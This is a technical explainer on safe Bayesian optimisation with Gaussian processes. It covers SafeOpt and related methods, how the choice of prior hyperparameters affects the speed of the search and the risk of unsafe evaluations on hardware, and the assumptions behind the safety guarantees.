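# Safe Bayesian optimisation with unknown constraints: how the prior is chosen and what the choice costs

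## What is safe Bayesian optimisation, and how does it choose what to try next?

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good setting of a system by experiment when some settings would cause damage and nobody knows beforehand which ones. It fits a statistical model to the experiments run so far, uses the model to identify untried settings that are very likely to be harmless, and runs the next experiment at one of those. Engineers have used it to tune quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots, and researchers have used it to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries.

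For example, an engineer might need to tune the controller of a motor-driven axis in a machine tool. The controller's gain sets how hard the motor pushes back when the axis strays from its commanded position. A higher gain makes the axis follow its commands more closely, but some gains excite a resonance in the frame, and the axis then vibrates hard enough to wreck a bearing. The machine came with a low gain that works but is slow, and nobody has mapped which gains cause resonance. The engineer wants to find the gain with the smallest tracking error without damaging the machine during the search.

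In this example, the setting x is the gain. The objective f(x) measures performance, and higher values are better, so the engineer can use the negative of the tracking error. The safety constraint g(x) measures the margin, which is the permitted vibration amplitude minus the largest amplitude in a test run. A setting is safe when g(x) ≥ 0. Both functions are black boxes, meaning the engineer has no formula for them and can only run a test, called an evaluation, that gives a noisy measurement of each.

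Many safety requirements fit this form. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) give the example of a robot near an obstacle, where g(x) is the smallest distance to the obstacle along the robot's path. They define g separately from the performance function because good performance doesn't guarantee safety. For example, a high-gain controller can have a low average tracking error and still overshoot and exceed the limits on its inputs.

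### Safe and constrained optimisation

Bayesian optimisation in general suits problems where running an experiment takes much more time or money than computing which one to run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied it to real control and robotics hardware, and gives its usual range as fewer than ten parameters, where tens of experiments may be enough. After each evaluation, the algorithm updates its model of f and then maximises an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful each setting would be as the next experiment. One common formula, GP-UCB, scores each setting by an optimistic estimate of f, the model's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

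This formula does not account for damage. Informative experiments tend to be far from anything already tried, because the model is least certain there. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) noted in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that running such experiments on a real machine often leads to unstable controllers and system failures early in the search.

An engineer can require a constraint to hold only for the final answer, or for every setting tried during the search. Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final answer to satisfy g(x) ≥ 0. Stenger and colleagues illustrate the need for a constraint with a controller tuned for low energy use. Without a limit on tracking error, the best answer is to set every gain to zero. A standard constrained method multiplies the expected improvement at each setting by the probability that the setting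 is feasible, then evaluates the setting with the highest product. The search may break the constraint many times along the way. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) note in *GoSafe* that this approach assumes failures have no consequences, which is reasonable in a simulator.

Safe Bayesian optimisation requires g(x) ≥ 0 at every evaluation. Because g is unknown and the measurements are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee this, so the usual guarantee is that all evaluations in a run are safe with high probability. Some less strict methods allow a fixed number of failures. The safe version is the relevant one for the machine axis, where one unsafe evaluation ruins a bearing.

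Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear position controller on a quadrotor under safety constraints, and the search stopped expanding when expanding further would have violated them. Without these constraints, the algorithm explored a larger region of settings and eventually evaluated an unsafe one.

### The Gaussian process model

The algorithm has to generalise from nearby evaluations to judge a setting it hasn't tried. Nearly all safe methods do this with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly Gaussian. A mean function m(x) gives the expected value at each setting before any data, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings. The prior consists of these two functions and their numerical constants, called hyperparameters.

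The best-known kernel is the squared exponential. With d for the distance between two settings, it is

k = ν exp(−d² / 2l²).

Here ν is the kernel variance, the square of the typical distance between the function and its prior mean, and l is the lengthscale, the distance over which function values stay correlated. A longer lengthscale assumes a smoother function, so each evaluation informs predictions at more distant settings. Function values at two settings one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to about 0.01 at three lengthscales.

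The squared exponential describes functions that are infinitely differentiable, which is a strong thing to assume of a vibrating machine. The Matérn family of kernels allows rougher functions. The member that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their quadrotor, Matérn 3/2, describes functions that are differentiable once:

k = ν (1 + √3 d/l) exp(−√3 d/l).

At a distance of one lengthscale, the Matérn 3/2 correlation is 0.48. When x has several components, each can have its own lengthscale, and d/l becomes a distance scaled separately along each axis. Stenger and colleagues found that comparisons of the two kernels on controller tuning gave ambiguous results, and they recommend starting with either. Safe applications most often use Matérn 3/2 with short lengthscales.

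Now suppose the engineer has made n evaluations and collected the measured margins in a vector y. Each measurement is the true g plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of evaluated settings, k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new setting x and the evaluated ones, **m** the vector of prior means at the evaluated settings, and I the identity matrix. The updated distribution, the posterior, is again a GP, with mean and variance

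μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − **m**)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The posterior mean starts from the prior mean and moves towards the measurements, most strongly where x correlates with the evaluated settings. The variance starts from its prior value, and each nearby evaluation reduces it. Because the measurements y appear only in the formula for the mean, σ(x) depends on where the engineer ran tests, not on the results, as long as the hyperparameters are fixed. A surprising result therefore changes the estimate but does not increase σ(x).

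The algorithm uses the posterior to form an interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every setting x, where β is the confidence multiplier and the ends of the interval are lower(x) and upper(x). Theoretical results give values of β for which, with a chosen probability, the intervals contain the true values at all settings and iterations simultaneously. Those values of β often make the intervals too wide to be practical, and most applications fix β at 2 or 3.

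In a small example for the machine axis, the gain is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The prior for the margin has mean 0, ν = 1 and l = 0.2 with a squared-exponential kernel, and we set τ² = 0.01 and β = 2. Before any test, the interval at every gain is 0 ± 2, so the pessimistic end is negative everywhere and no setting can be classed as safe. The engineer then runs the factory gain, 0.30, and measures a margin of 1.5, which gives the following posterior.

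| Gain | μ | σ | lower | upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 0.35 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.66 | −0.20 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.95 | −1.41 | 2.37 |

The lower end of the predicted range for the margin crosses zero at a gain of about 0.43. At 0.45, the best estimate of the margin is still comfortably positive, but the range includes negative values. With a Matérn 3/2 kernel and the same constants, the lower end would cross zero at about 0.39.

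### SafeOpt, step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their version has one unknown function, f, which must stay above a threshold h, so g(x) = f(x) − h in the notation used here. It was meant for cases such as film recommendation, where the system should never suggest a film that the user would strongly dislike. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm in 2016 to constraints separate from the objective, and the steps below follow their version. Both versions work on a finite grid of settings.

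The search starts from a safe seed, one or more settings that the engineer already trusts. As the calculation above shows, a prior with mean zero is not enough to establish that any setting is safe, so without a seed the first experiment might be unsafe. In robotics the seed usually comes from a simulation or from experience, and it can perform badly. The factory gain is a typical seed.

Next the algorithm updates the intervals for f and g. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones at the same setting, so the bounds can only tighten. The safe set therefore never shrinks, which is necessary for the convergence proof.

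It then extends the safe set. The original rule uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how steeply g can change. If the pessimistic value at a setting x already in the safe set is lower(x), then g cannot have fallen below zero at any x′ close enough to x. The rule adds every x′ for which

lower(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

On the machine axis, lower(0.30) is 1.29. If the margin can change by at most 10 units per unit of gain, every gain within 0.129 of the factory setting counts as safe under the rule, up to about 0.43.

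Inside the safe set, the algorithm marks two groups of settings. The possible maximisers could still turn out to be the best, because their optimistic value for f is at least as high as the highest pessimistic value for f anywhere in the safe set. A setting that fails this test cannot be the optimum of the current safe set, so the algorithm need not evaluate it to improve performance.

The possible expanders are the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set. For each safe setting x, the algorithm assumes that g(x) equals its optimistic value, upper(x), and checks whether the Lipschitz rule would then classify any setting outside the current set as safe. If so, x is a possible expander. These settings usually lie near the edge of the safe set.

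Finally, the algorithm evaluates whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval, adds the result to the data, and recomputes the intervals. Sampling expanders eventually either enlarges the safe set or shows that it cannot grow, and sampling maximisers narrows down the best setting. At any point the algorithm can recommend the safe setting with the highest lower bound on f. The engineer can stop once no maximiser or expander has an interval wider than some tolerance ε.

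A single rule therefore handles both exploration and exploitation. It favours exploration at first because the intervals are usually widest at the edge of the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues observed this when tuning a Parrot AR.Drone to move one metre sideways. They tuned two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive values that were certain to cause a crash. The seed was a stable but poor controller at (−0.4, −0.4). The first few evaluations stayed close to it, the next ones were spread coarsely to find the limits of the safe region, and later ones clustered around the best controller. In 30 experiments the algorithm found a smooth, fast response and evaluated no setting below the safety threshold.

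If a rule chooses points by interval width and f and g are in different units, the function with the larger numbers dominates the choice. To correct this, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing the uncertainties by the prior variances.

### Working from the GP bounds alone

The Lipschitz constant is awkward to ask an engineer for. On the machine axis, setting it to 20 when 10 would be enough halves the distance from the first evaluation over which gains are classed as safe. Setting it to 5 doubles that distance, so gains up to about 0.56 are classed as safe, but if the true margin falls by 10 units per unit of gain, it is well below zero at 0.56. The kernel also contains an assumption about how fast g can vary, so the constant is a second assumption about the same property, and the two may be inconsistent.

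Sui and colleagues noted in 2015 that the GP's own intervals could also be used to show that settings are safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant in their quadrotor work. Their safe set consists of the seed and every setting with lower(x) ≥ 0. Applying this rule to the table gives the example's limit of 0.43.

To find expanders, the algorithm adds an artificial, noise-free data point at x with the value upper(x), recomputes the posterior, and counts how many new settings would pass the test. For example, at a gain of 0.43, the edge of the safe set on the machine axis, the interval runs from about 0 to 2.39. An artificial measurement of 2.39 there would extend the safe set to a gain of about 0.65, so 0.43 is an expander. A real evaluation will probably return a lower value. If it returns 1.2, the predicted mean, the edge moves to about 0.53. Recomputing the posterior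 for every candidate is slow, but the algorithm only needs the most uncertain expander and can skip the rest.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that every setting in the simplified algorithm's safe set is safe, as long as the intervals contain the true function. They could not carry over the proof that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach, because how a GP generalises depends on the particular noisy measurements it has received. The simplification also makes safety depend entirely on the prior. In the original algorithm, either a wrong kernel or a wrong Lipschitz constant can cause a failure, whereas here the kernel and its hyperparameters alone determine how far from each evaluated setting the algorithm can infer safety. Most hardware studies use this simplified version.

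### GoOSE and other ways to choose

SafeOpt expands the safe set wherever it can, whether or not the added settings could be good. If the best gain is clearly near 0.4, it will still evaluate settings at the lower edge, at 0.17. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) proposed an alternative, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which expands the safe set only towards settings that matter for the objective. It can be added to any optimiser that does not account for safety, such as GP-UCB.

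GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic safe set holds the settings that are safe with high probability, as in SafeOpt. The optimistic safe set holds those that could still prove safe if g took its most favourable plausible values. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) gives a form in which a setting x′ belongs to the optimistic set when upper(x) − L·d(x, x′) − ε ≥ 0 for some x in the pessimistic set. The ordinary optimiser proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, the algorithm evaluates it. If not, the algorithm ranks the settings of uncertain safety by how useful they would be for extending the pessimistic set towards the proposal, and evaluates safe settings that could show the most useful ones to be safe. This continues until the proposal enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one, in which case the optimiser proposes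 another setting.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt on functions drawn at random from a GP, 40 in one dimension and 10 in two. GoOSE's regret fell faster in both cases, and its advantage was greater in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. In a related task, planning a safe route across simulated grid worlds, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than a method that explores without regard to the destination. These gains were observed in experiments and are not guaranteed, since in the worst case GoOSE may have to explore as much as the older methods, as its bound on the number of evaluations reflects. The optimisation tests were also favourable to all the algorithms, because the functions came from a GP and a single function served as both objective and constraint.

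*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first expands the safe set until it stops growing and then runs an ordinary optimiser inside it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that evaluates the safe setting expected to most reduce uncertainty about whether some other setting is safe, rather than choosing by interval width. This method needs no Lipschitz constant and no grid. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) later combined it with a criterion for learning the value of the optimum.

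These methods differ in which points they evaluate within the safe set, but all of them require a point's pessimistic bound to satisfy the constraint before the point enters the set. They therefore depend on the prior in the same way.

### The best setting within safe reach

No safe method can guarantee finding the best setting overall, so Sui and colleagues define the best value that a safe method could reach. Suppose measurements gave g to within ε at every setting in some set S. The algorithm could then add every setting x for which g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S. Call the enlarged set Rε(S). Starting from the seed S₀ and repeating this step until it adds no new settings gives the largest set that a safe algorithm could certify as safe with measurements of that accuracy. The highest value of f in this set is the safely reachable optimum, f⋆.

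SafeOpt's guarantee refers to this value. Under its assumptions, which concern the smoothness of the functions, the noise and the safety of the seed, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every evaluation is safe, and after a finite number of evaluations the recommended setting has an f within ε of f⋆. The theorem gives that number as the smallest t satisfying

t / (β² γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε².

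N is the number of grid settings that could be reached safely if g were known perfectly, γ measures how much t evaluations can reveal about the function under the chosen kernel, and C depends only on the noise. Both β and γ grow with t, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by at least four. A finer grid also raises the bound. The bound is a worst case, far above the 30 or so evaluations used to tune the quadrotor.

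SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the settings it can reach from the seed without passing through unsafe ones. Suppose the frame of the machine axis resonates at gains between 0.62 and 0.70, and gains above 0.70 are quiet again and track better than any lower gain. Starting from 0.30, SafeOpt will expand its safe set towards 0.62 and stop as the safety margin shrinks. The better gains are safe to use, but every route to them passes through the resonance. Sui and colleagues make the same point in the StageOpt paper about safe regions that are not connected to the seed's. With two gains to tune, there may be a way round if the resonance occupies an enclosed region of the plane rather than a band right across it. SafeOpt also cannot cross a passage where the true margin is positive but smaller than the tolerance ε.

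Crossing such a gap takes more than a model of g. GoSafe, the method of Baumann and colleagues, monitors the robot's state during an experiment and switches to a learned backup controller when danger is near. This lets it try settings outside the safe set, and under suitable assumptions on the dynamics it converges to the global optimum. The method depends on interrupting a test in time, which is plausible for a vibration that builds up over several seconds but not for one that snaps a part at once.

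### Regret and violations

Two quantities measure how well a search has gone. The first is regret, the gap f⋆ − f(x̂) between the best achievable safe value, f⋆, and the value at the setting x̂ that the algorithm would recommend after n evaluations. Turchetta and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts every experiment, the average of f⋆ − f(x) over all settings x evaluated in the run. The choice of measure can change how algorithms rank. For example, StageOpt spends its first stage on the boundary of the safe set, so its average regret is high for a while, even if the setting it recommends at the end is excellent.

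Regret is measured against f⋆, the reachable optimum, so an algorithm stuck below the resonance at 0.62 can have zero regret even though a gain of 0.75 would be far better. A better seed, such as 0.80, would change f⋆ as well as the search. On a real machine nobody knows f⋆, so exact regret figures come from simulated functions.

A violation, or unsafe evaluation, is an evaluation at a setting where the true g(x) is below zero. Because measurements are noisy, a safe setting can give a reading slightly below zero, and an unsafe one can give a reading slightly above it. The probability δ in SafeOpt's theorem applies to the whole run, so with δ = 0.05 at least 95 runs in 100 should, on average, contain no violation. A constant β of 2 or 3 gives a weaker guarantee because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues note, it roughly limits the chance of failure at each iteration, and those chances add up over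 a long search.

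## How do the prior's settings change speed and risk?

The algorithm uses a pessimistic bound on g to decide which settings it may test. This bound depends on five numbers in the model of g: the lengthscale l, the kernel variance ν, the prior mean, the noise variance τ² and the confidence multiplier β. An error in one direction makes the algorithm accept too few settings, which slows or stalls the search, while an error in the other direction makes it accept dangerous settings, which it may then test.

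### One observation, worked through

On the machine axis, suppose the engineer tests one gain and measures a margin y with almost no noise. The prior mean is zero and the kernel is squared exponential. The margin at a second gain, a distance d away, has a correlation of r = exp(−d²/2l²) with the margin at the tested one, and the posterior formulas reduce to

μ = r y and σ² = ν(1 − r²).

The algorithm certifies the second gain, meaning it classes the gain as safe, when μ − βσ ≥ 0. Solving this for r gives

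r² ≥ β²ν / (y² + β²ν),

and putting in the formula for r gives the largest distance at which a gain still qualifies:

d = l √ln(1 + y²/(β²ν)).

With y = 1, β = 2 and ν = 1, this distance is 0.47l.

Now let the true margin be g = 1 − 10d, so gains more than 0.1 away are unsafe. A model with l = 0.1 certifies gains up to 0.047 away as safe, and the true margin there is 0.53. A model with l = 0.3 certifies gains up to 0.142 away, where the true margin is −0.42. At that distance, the second model's best estimate of the margin is 0.89, and its estimated probability of a negative margin is only 2.3%. SafeOpt tends to evaluate the edge of the safe set first, so with l = 0.3 its next evaluation would probably be unsafe.

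The search is much faster with the longer lengthscale where the region really is safe. If the margin stays at 1 along a stretch of length 1 and each step uses only the newest observation, crossing the stretch takes about 22 steps with l = 0.1 and about 8 with l = 0.3. Both counts are somewhat high, because a real search also uses older observations, which lengthen the steps. With l = 0.1, for example, the second step is about 0.060 instead of 0.047. The ratio between the counts still holds. The difference grows with the number of parameters. With two parameters, covering the same area in steps a third as long takes about nine times as many evaluations.

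The next table starts from a model that suits this constraint, with l = 0.2, ν = 1, β = 2, a prior mean of zero and no noise. After a reading of 1, the model classifies gains up to 0.094 from the measured one as safe, just inside the true limit of 0.1. Each row changes one setting, first to a more cautious value and then to a less cautious one.

| Number changed | Cautious value | Certified distance | Bold value | Certified distance |
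|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthscale | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.3 | 0.142 |
| Kernel variance | 4 | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Prior mean | −1 | 0.086 | 1 | 0.107 |
| Noise standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.094 |
| β | 3 | 0.065 | 1 | 0.167 |

The zero-noise entry is the starting model itself, which becomes dangerous only if the readings are in fact noisy.

### Lengthscale and kernel variance

A lengthscale that is too long makes the search unsafe, because one good reading makes the model too confident about distant points, while one that is too short makes the search slow. A kernel variance that is too small makes the search unsafe by making the model's confidence intervals too narrow, while one that is too large slows it by making them wider than necessary. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) write that these two hyperparameters influence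 the intervals most.

The lengthscale l and the prior variance ν also have to be chosen together. When y is small compared with β√ν, the certified distance is close to y·l/(β√ν). A Lipschitz rule with constant L would give y/L, so the prior behaves roughly like a Lipschitz constant of β√ν/l. In the worked example, this constant is 20 for l = 0.1, twice the true slope of 10, and 6.7 for l = 0.3, which is too low. Berkenkamp and colleagues also note that the steepness a kernel allows for depends on √ν/l. An error in l can therefore offset an error in ν. With l = 0.3 and ν = 4, the certified distance is 0.074, which is safe again.

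By the same approximation, if the implied slope is twice the true one, each step of a cautious search covers about half of the remaining distance to the real limit. Starting from the tested gain, the search with l = 0.1 reaches 0.047, then 0.073, then 0.087, and keeps approaching 0.1 without crossing it.

A change of units can make ν wrong. Under a GP prior, the function's value at any given point lies within √ν of its prior mean with probability 0.68, so ν has to match the scale of the measurements. If the engineer starts recording the margin in units ten times smaller, a reading of 1 becomes 10 and ν should rise by a factor of 100. If ν stays at 1, the model with l = 0.2 certifies gains up to 0.36 away instead of 0.094.

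A single lengthscale may also suit one part of the range and not another. The usual kernels are stationary, meaning the correlation between two settings depends only on the distance between them. On the machine axis, the margin might hardly change at low gains and then fall sharply near the resonance. A lengthscale that suits the low gains would be too long near the resonance, where an error does the most damage. To be safe there, the engineer has to choose l for the steepest part and accept slow progress everywhere else.

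### Prior mean

A prior mean of zero for g places every untested setting on the safety limit, with even odds of being safe. The higher the mean, the less cautious the search. The mean has little effect close to a tested gain, as the table shows, because the measurement there has more influence on the posterior. Far from the data, the posterior returns to the prior, so the mean determines whether a setting is certified as safe. With ν = 1 and β = 2, a prior mean of 2 is enough to certify every gain on the axis before the first test.

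An engineer can raise the prior mean by accident when standardising the observations, which means shifting and scaling them to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Stenger and colleagues recommend standardising, together with a zero or constant prior mean, for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This is sensible for an objective but risky for a constraint, because the margins measured in a safe search come almost entirely from safe settings. Their average is therefore positive, and standardising moves the prior mean from the safety limit up to that average. If the measured margins average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a standardised model with ν = 1 and β = 2 predicts a margin between 0.5 and 2.5 at every distant setting, so all of those settings would pass the safety test.

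An optimistic prior mean led to unsafe evaluations on a full-size electric racing car, the DevBot 2.0. Wischnewski (2023) describes the experiment in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*, having first published it in a 2019 conference paper with Johannes Betz and Boris Lohmann. The experiment tuned a scale factor on the accelerations that the car's trajectory planner allowed, aiming to raise it as far as possible. Three quantities had to stay below their limits throughout each lap: the difference in slip angle between the front and rear axles, the largest wheel slip, and the car's distance from its planned path. The margin g for each is the limit minus the largest value in the lap.

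In manual driving, factors below 1.0 had not seemed critical, and the researchers built this into the prior. For each quantity they used an exponential prior mean that reaches the limit at a factor of 1.0 and about three times the limit at 1.2. They paired this mean with a Matérn 3/2 kernel and a short lengthscale of 0.04, so that the search would take cautious steps near the limit of grip.

With these numbers, much of the range counts as safe under the prior before the car has driven a lap. At a factor of 0.83, for example, the prior for wheel slip has a mean of 3.9% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Even a bound three standard deviations above the mean is below 7%, and the limit is 10%. The other two constraints also pass at 0.83.

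The car then drove 14 laps at the Monteblanco circuit in Spain and exceeded the wheel-slip limit on some of them. Wischnewski attributes these violations to a mismatch between the prior mean and the car's actual behaviour. The safety driver noticed no instability and the data showed none, and Wischnewski thinks the 10% limit was too strict for this car. The algorithm settled on a factor of 0.83, compared with 0.9 from manual tuning.

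Stenger and colleagues cite the same experiment as a case of misspecified GP hyperparameters, which is right only if the term includes the prior mean. The lengthscale was short, which is usually the cautious choice, but here it probably made things worse. At l = 0.04, the correlation between two factors 0.1 apart is only 0.07, so a bad reading at one hardly changes the prediction at the other. One lap at a factor of 0.5 produced high wheel slip because the car had started from a standstill, but the search continued because other factors still counted as safe under the prior. A short lengthscale is cautious when the prior mean is at or below the safety limit, but if the mean is optimistic, a bad reading corrects it only at nearby factors.

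### Noise variance

The noise variance determines how much weight the model gives to a single reading. It has to cover more than sensor error, and Berkenkamp and colleagues also include random disturbances and variation in the starting conditions. On their quadrotor, the sensors were accurate and the noise term mostly represented small differences in starting position.

If the assumed noise variance τ² is too large, the search is too cautious. With ν = 1, β = 2 and a reading of 1, an assumed noise standard deviation above about 0.46 means that the model cannot classify even the gain the engineer has just tested as safe. That seed stays in the safe set only because the engineer put it there, and the search has to test it again before it can try any other gain.

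If τ² is too small, a reading that is too high by chance can make the search unsafe. Suppose the true margin at the seed is 0.5 and falls by 10 per unit of gain, so gains more than 0.05 away are unsafe. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the first reading is 1.0. A model with l = 0.2 and almost no assumed noise certifies gains up to 0.094 away as safe, but the true margin there is about −0.44. With τ² set to the true noise variance, the same model would certify nothing from that reading.

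The noise level is the easiest of the five numbers to measure, because the engineer can repeat the seed several times before the search. Stenger and colleagues suggest using such repeats to find a suitable range for the noise. But the repeats measure noise at only one setting, and on the machine axis, readings may well scatter more near the resonance, where the safe set also ends. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that most safe algorithms assume noise of constant spread with few extreme values, which many applications do not satisfy. Their method uses a finite set of noise samples to derive a high-probability bound on the noise, then builds that bound into the confidence intervals. They tested it on synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm.

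Extreme readings can also stall a search. In simulation, a single reading over a limit made Wischnewski's algorithm return to a lower factor for a few laps. He warns that with a short lengthscale, an outlier can block further progress entirely, because the algorithm does not retest that point.

The posterior interval describes only the average margin at a setting, but a machine can break in a single bad run. Wind or dirt on the track can make one lap worse than the average, and more data does not remove this variation. Wischnewski therefore tightened the limits by requiring the margin g(x) to be at least p times the standard deviation of the lap-to-lap variation, with p chosen to match the failure probability he was willing to accept.

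### The confidence multiplier

In the one-observation formula, β appears only in the product β√ν, so doubling β has the same effect as quadrupling ν. Raising β from 2 to 3 cuts the certified distance from 0.47l to 0.32l. For the model with l = 0.1, crossing the safe stretch then takes 31 steps instead of 22.

If everything else in the model is right, β also sets how risky each evaluation can be. A setting exactly on the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe with β = 2 and a 0.13% chance with β = 3. Over 30 evaluations, all on the edge, the chance of at least one violation is about 50% with β = 2 and 4% with β = 3. A real search has a lower risk because many of its evaluations are well inside the safe set.

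A larger β also protects against moderate errors in the other settings. With l = 0.3, the model certified unsafe gains at β = 2, but at β = 3 it certifies gains only up to 0.097 away, just inside the limit. With l = 0.5, β = 3 is not enough, and the model certifies gains up to 0.162 away. The β needed for a proven guarantee depends on further information about the true function.

### Why the two errors differ

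The engineer can see when a prior is too conservative, because the safe set barely grows. In the worst case, the search never leaves the seed. If SafeOpt's grid points are 0.05 apart and the model certifies gains as safe only up to 0.047 from the seed, the search cannot reach even the nearest grid point. Measuring the seed again doesn't help if the first reading was already precise. Such a prior wastes time but damages nothing, and the engineer can stop and reconsider the settings.

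An overconfident prior seems to work well until a violation occurs, because the safe set grows quickly and the intervals are narrow. A safe test may reveal the error earlier. In the worked example, the model with l = 0.3 predicts a margin between 0.66 and 1.32 at a distance of 0.05, but the true margin there is 0.5, so a test would have safely exposed the error. SafeOpt samples at the edge of the safe set instead of running such tests. If the hyperparameters are fixed, even a violation doesn't widen the intervals, so the model stays overconfident.

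This asymmetry applies only to the model of the constraint. The objective f has its own GP, and errors in that GP reduce performance. If the lengthscale for f is too long, for example, the algorithm may rule out the best setting without testing it, but this won't break the machine.

### What engineers choose in practice

Of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 16 used safe exploration. Many of these 16 used the usual β of 2 or 3 and a Matérn 3/2 kernel with short lengthscales, and held the hyperparameters fixed throughout the search. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them because re-estimating them from data the search selects can leave the true function outside the model's confidence intervals.

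The fixed values come largely from judgement. For the quadrotor's two linear gains, each with a range of 0.7, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the lengthscale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance greatly. They set √ν to 5% of the initial controller's performance and the noise standard deviation to 10%. For the nonlinear controller, they set √ν to 20% of the initial performance because they hoped for an improvement of roughly that size.

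Informative prior means are rare. Stenger and colleagues counted only three papers, out of the 110 they reviewed, that reported a mean other than zero or a constant. The true number is at least four, because their count omits the racing-car paper, which is among the 110 and uses exponential means. The reviewers attribute the rarity to engineers usually having no further knowledge to put into the mean.

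Common practice therefore favours cautious settings, but these can slow the optimisation. In simulation, Wischnewski found that the racing-car algorithm converged very slowly near the limit of grip, which he attributes to its conservative settings. Deciding to be cautious also does not determine which values to use. Stenger and colleagues observe that it is not always clear how to set the hyperparameters for a truly unknown function. Rothfuss and colleagues report that people typically choose them very conservatively or tune them by trial and error, which is a poor method when an error can destroy the equipment.

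### Comparing lengthscales between papers

Papers define the lengthscale differently, so an engineer cannot copy a published value without checking the formula behind it. Rothfuss and colleagues write the squared exponential as exp(−d²/l²), without the factor of 2 in the denominator, so dividing their l by √2 converts it to the form used here. The Matérn 3/2 kernel gives yet another correlation for the same l. The table shows how far a model with l = 0.3 reaches under each formula after a noiseless reading of 1, with β = 2, ν = 1 and a prior mean of zero.

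| Kernel with l = 0.3 | Certified distance |
|---|---|
| exp(−d²/2l²) | 0.142 |
| exp(−d²/l²) | 0.100 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.095 |

If the true limit is 0.1, the first model is clearly unsafe, the second is right at the limit and the third is just inside it.

The values of these settings also depend on units and notation. The quadrotor's lengthscale of 0.05 is in raw gain units and becomes 0.07 if the gains are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares lengthscales of 1 and 4 for tuning the tilt and beamwidth of an antenna, but these numbers mean little without the range of each parameter. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the multiplier as the square root of β, so a β of 4 in their notation is a multiplier of 2. A fair comparison between two priors uses the distance at which the correlation falls to a fixed value, such as 0.5, divided by the width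 of the range searched.

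## What must be known for the safety guarantee to hold?

SafeOpt evaluates only safe settings if the seed is safe and the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for the margin contains the true g(x) at every setting, after every evaluation. Then g(x) ≥ lower(x), so every setting with lower(x) ≥ 0 is safe. If L is also a true upper limit on the slope of g, every setting that the Lipschitz rule adds, step by step outwards from the seed, is safe too.

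If all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, the whole run is safe with at least that probability. A 95% interval at one setting chosen in advance is not enough, because the algorithm searches the whole range for settings that look safe and tends to find those where the model overestimates safety. The multiplier β must be large enough for the intervals to hold at every setting simultaneously, and how large that is depends on what the engineer can assume about g.

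### A random function or a fixed one

In the Bayesian reading, g is a random draw from the GP prior. The posterior is then the exact distribution of g given the data, and the chance that g(x) lies more than β standard deviations from μ(x) is at most exp(−β²/2). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, add up these chances over all M settings on a grid and over all iterations n, which gives

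β = √(2 ln(M π² n² / 6δ)).

For 100 gains and δ = 0.05, β is 4.0 at the first iteration and 5.5 at the thirtieth. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses this formula for safe optimisation, with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm because the intervals must be valid for both f and g. The safety guarantee requires no Lipschitz constant or other measure of how complex g is, but the prior has to be right.

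The probability in this reading is over both the draw of the function and the noise. An engineer who tuned many machines, with margins distributed as the prior describes, would break the constraint in at most 5% of runs. This is less reassuring to an engineer with only one machine, because it could be one of the few on which nearly every run fails.

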